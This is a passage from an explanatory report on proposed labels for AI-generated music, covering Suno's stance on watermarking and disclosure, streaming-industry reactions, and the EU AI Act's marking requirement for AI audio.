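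Most songs that people release straight from Suno would therefore count as AI-Generated, even if the user wrote the lyrics, because Suno performs the vocal. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with his producers. A song made this way might need no label if none of Suno's audio remained in the final recording.

Suno replied that it believed "transparency is important" and was investing in watermarking, audio fingerprinting and tools for artists to disclose their use of AI. But it wanted artists and platforms to decide how to handle the issue, and did not commit to the two labels. The Digital Media Association, which represents Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube, welcomed better information about recordings but did not say whether its members would adopt the labels, while Deezer already had its own.

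Suno became more specific about watermarks after losing to GEMA in Munich. Shulman (2026) set out the company's principles on August 6 in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*. MusicRadar's *We have “a clear set of principles”* reports that he promised Suno would "soon" watermark its songs, and treats the post as an attempt to limit the damage from the ruling. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio in a form that software can detect, whether or not the model is general-purpose.
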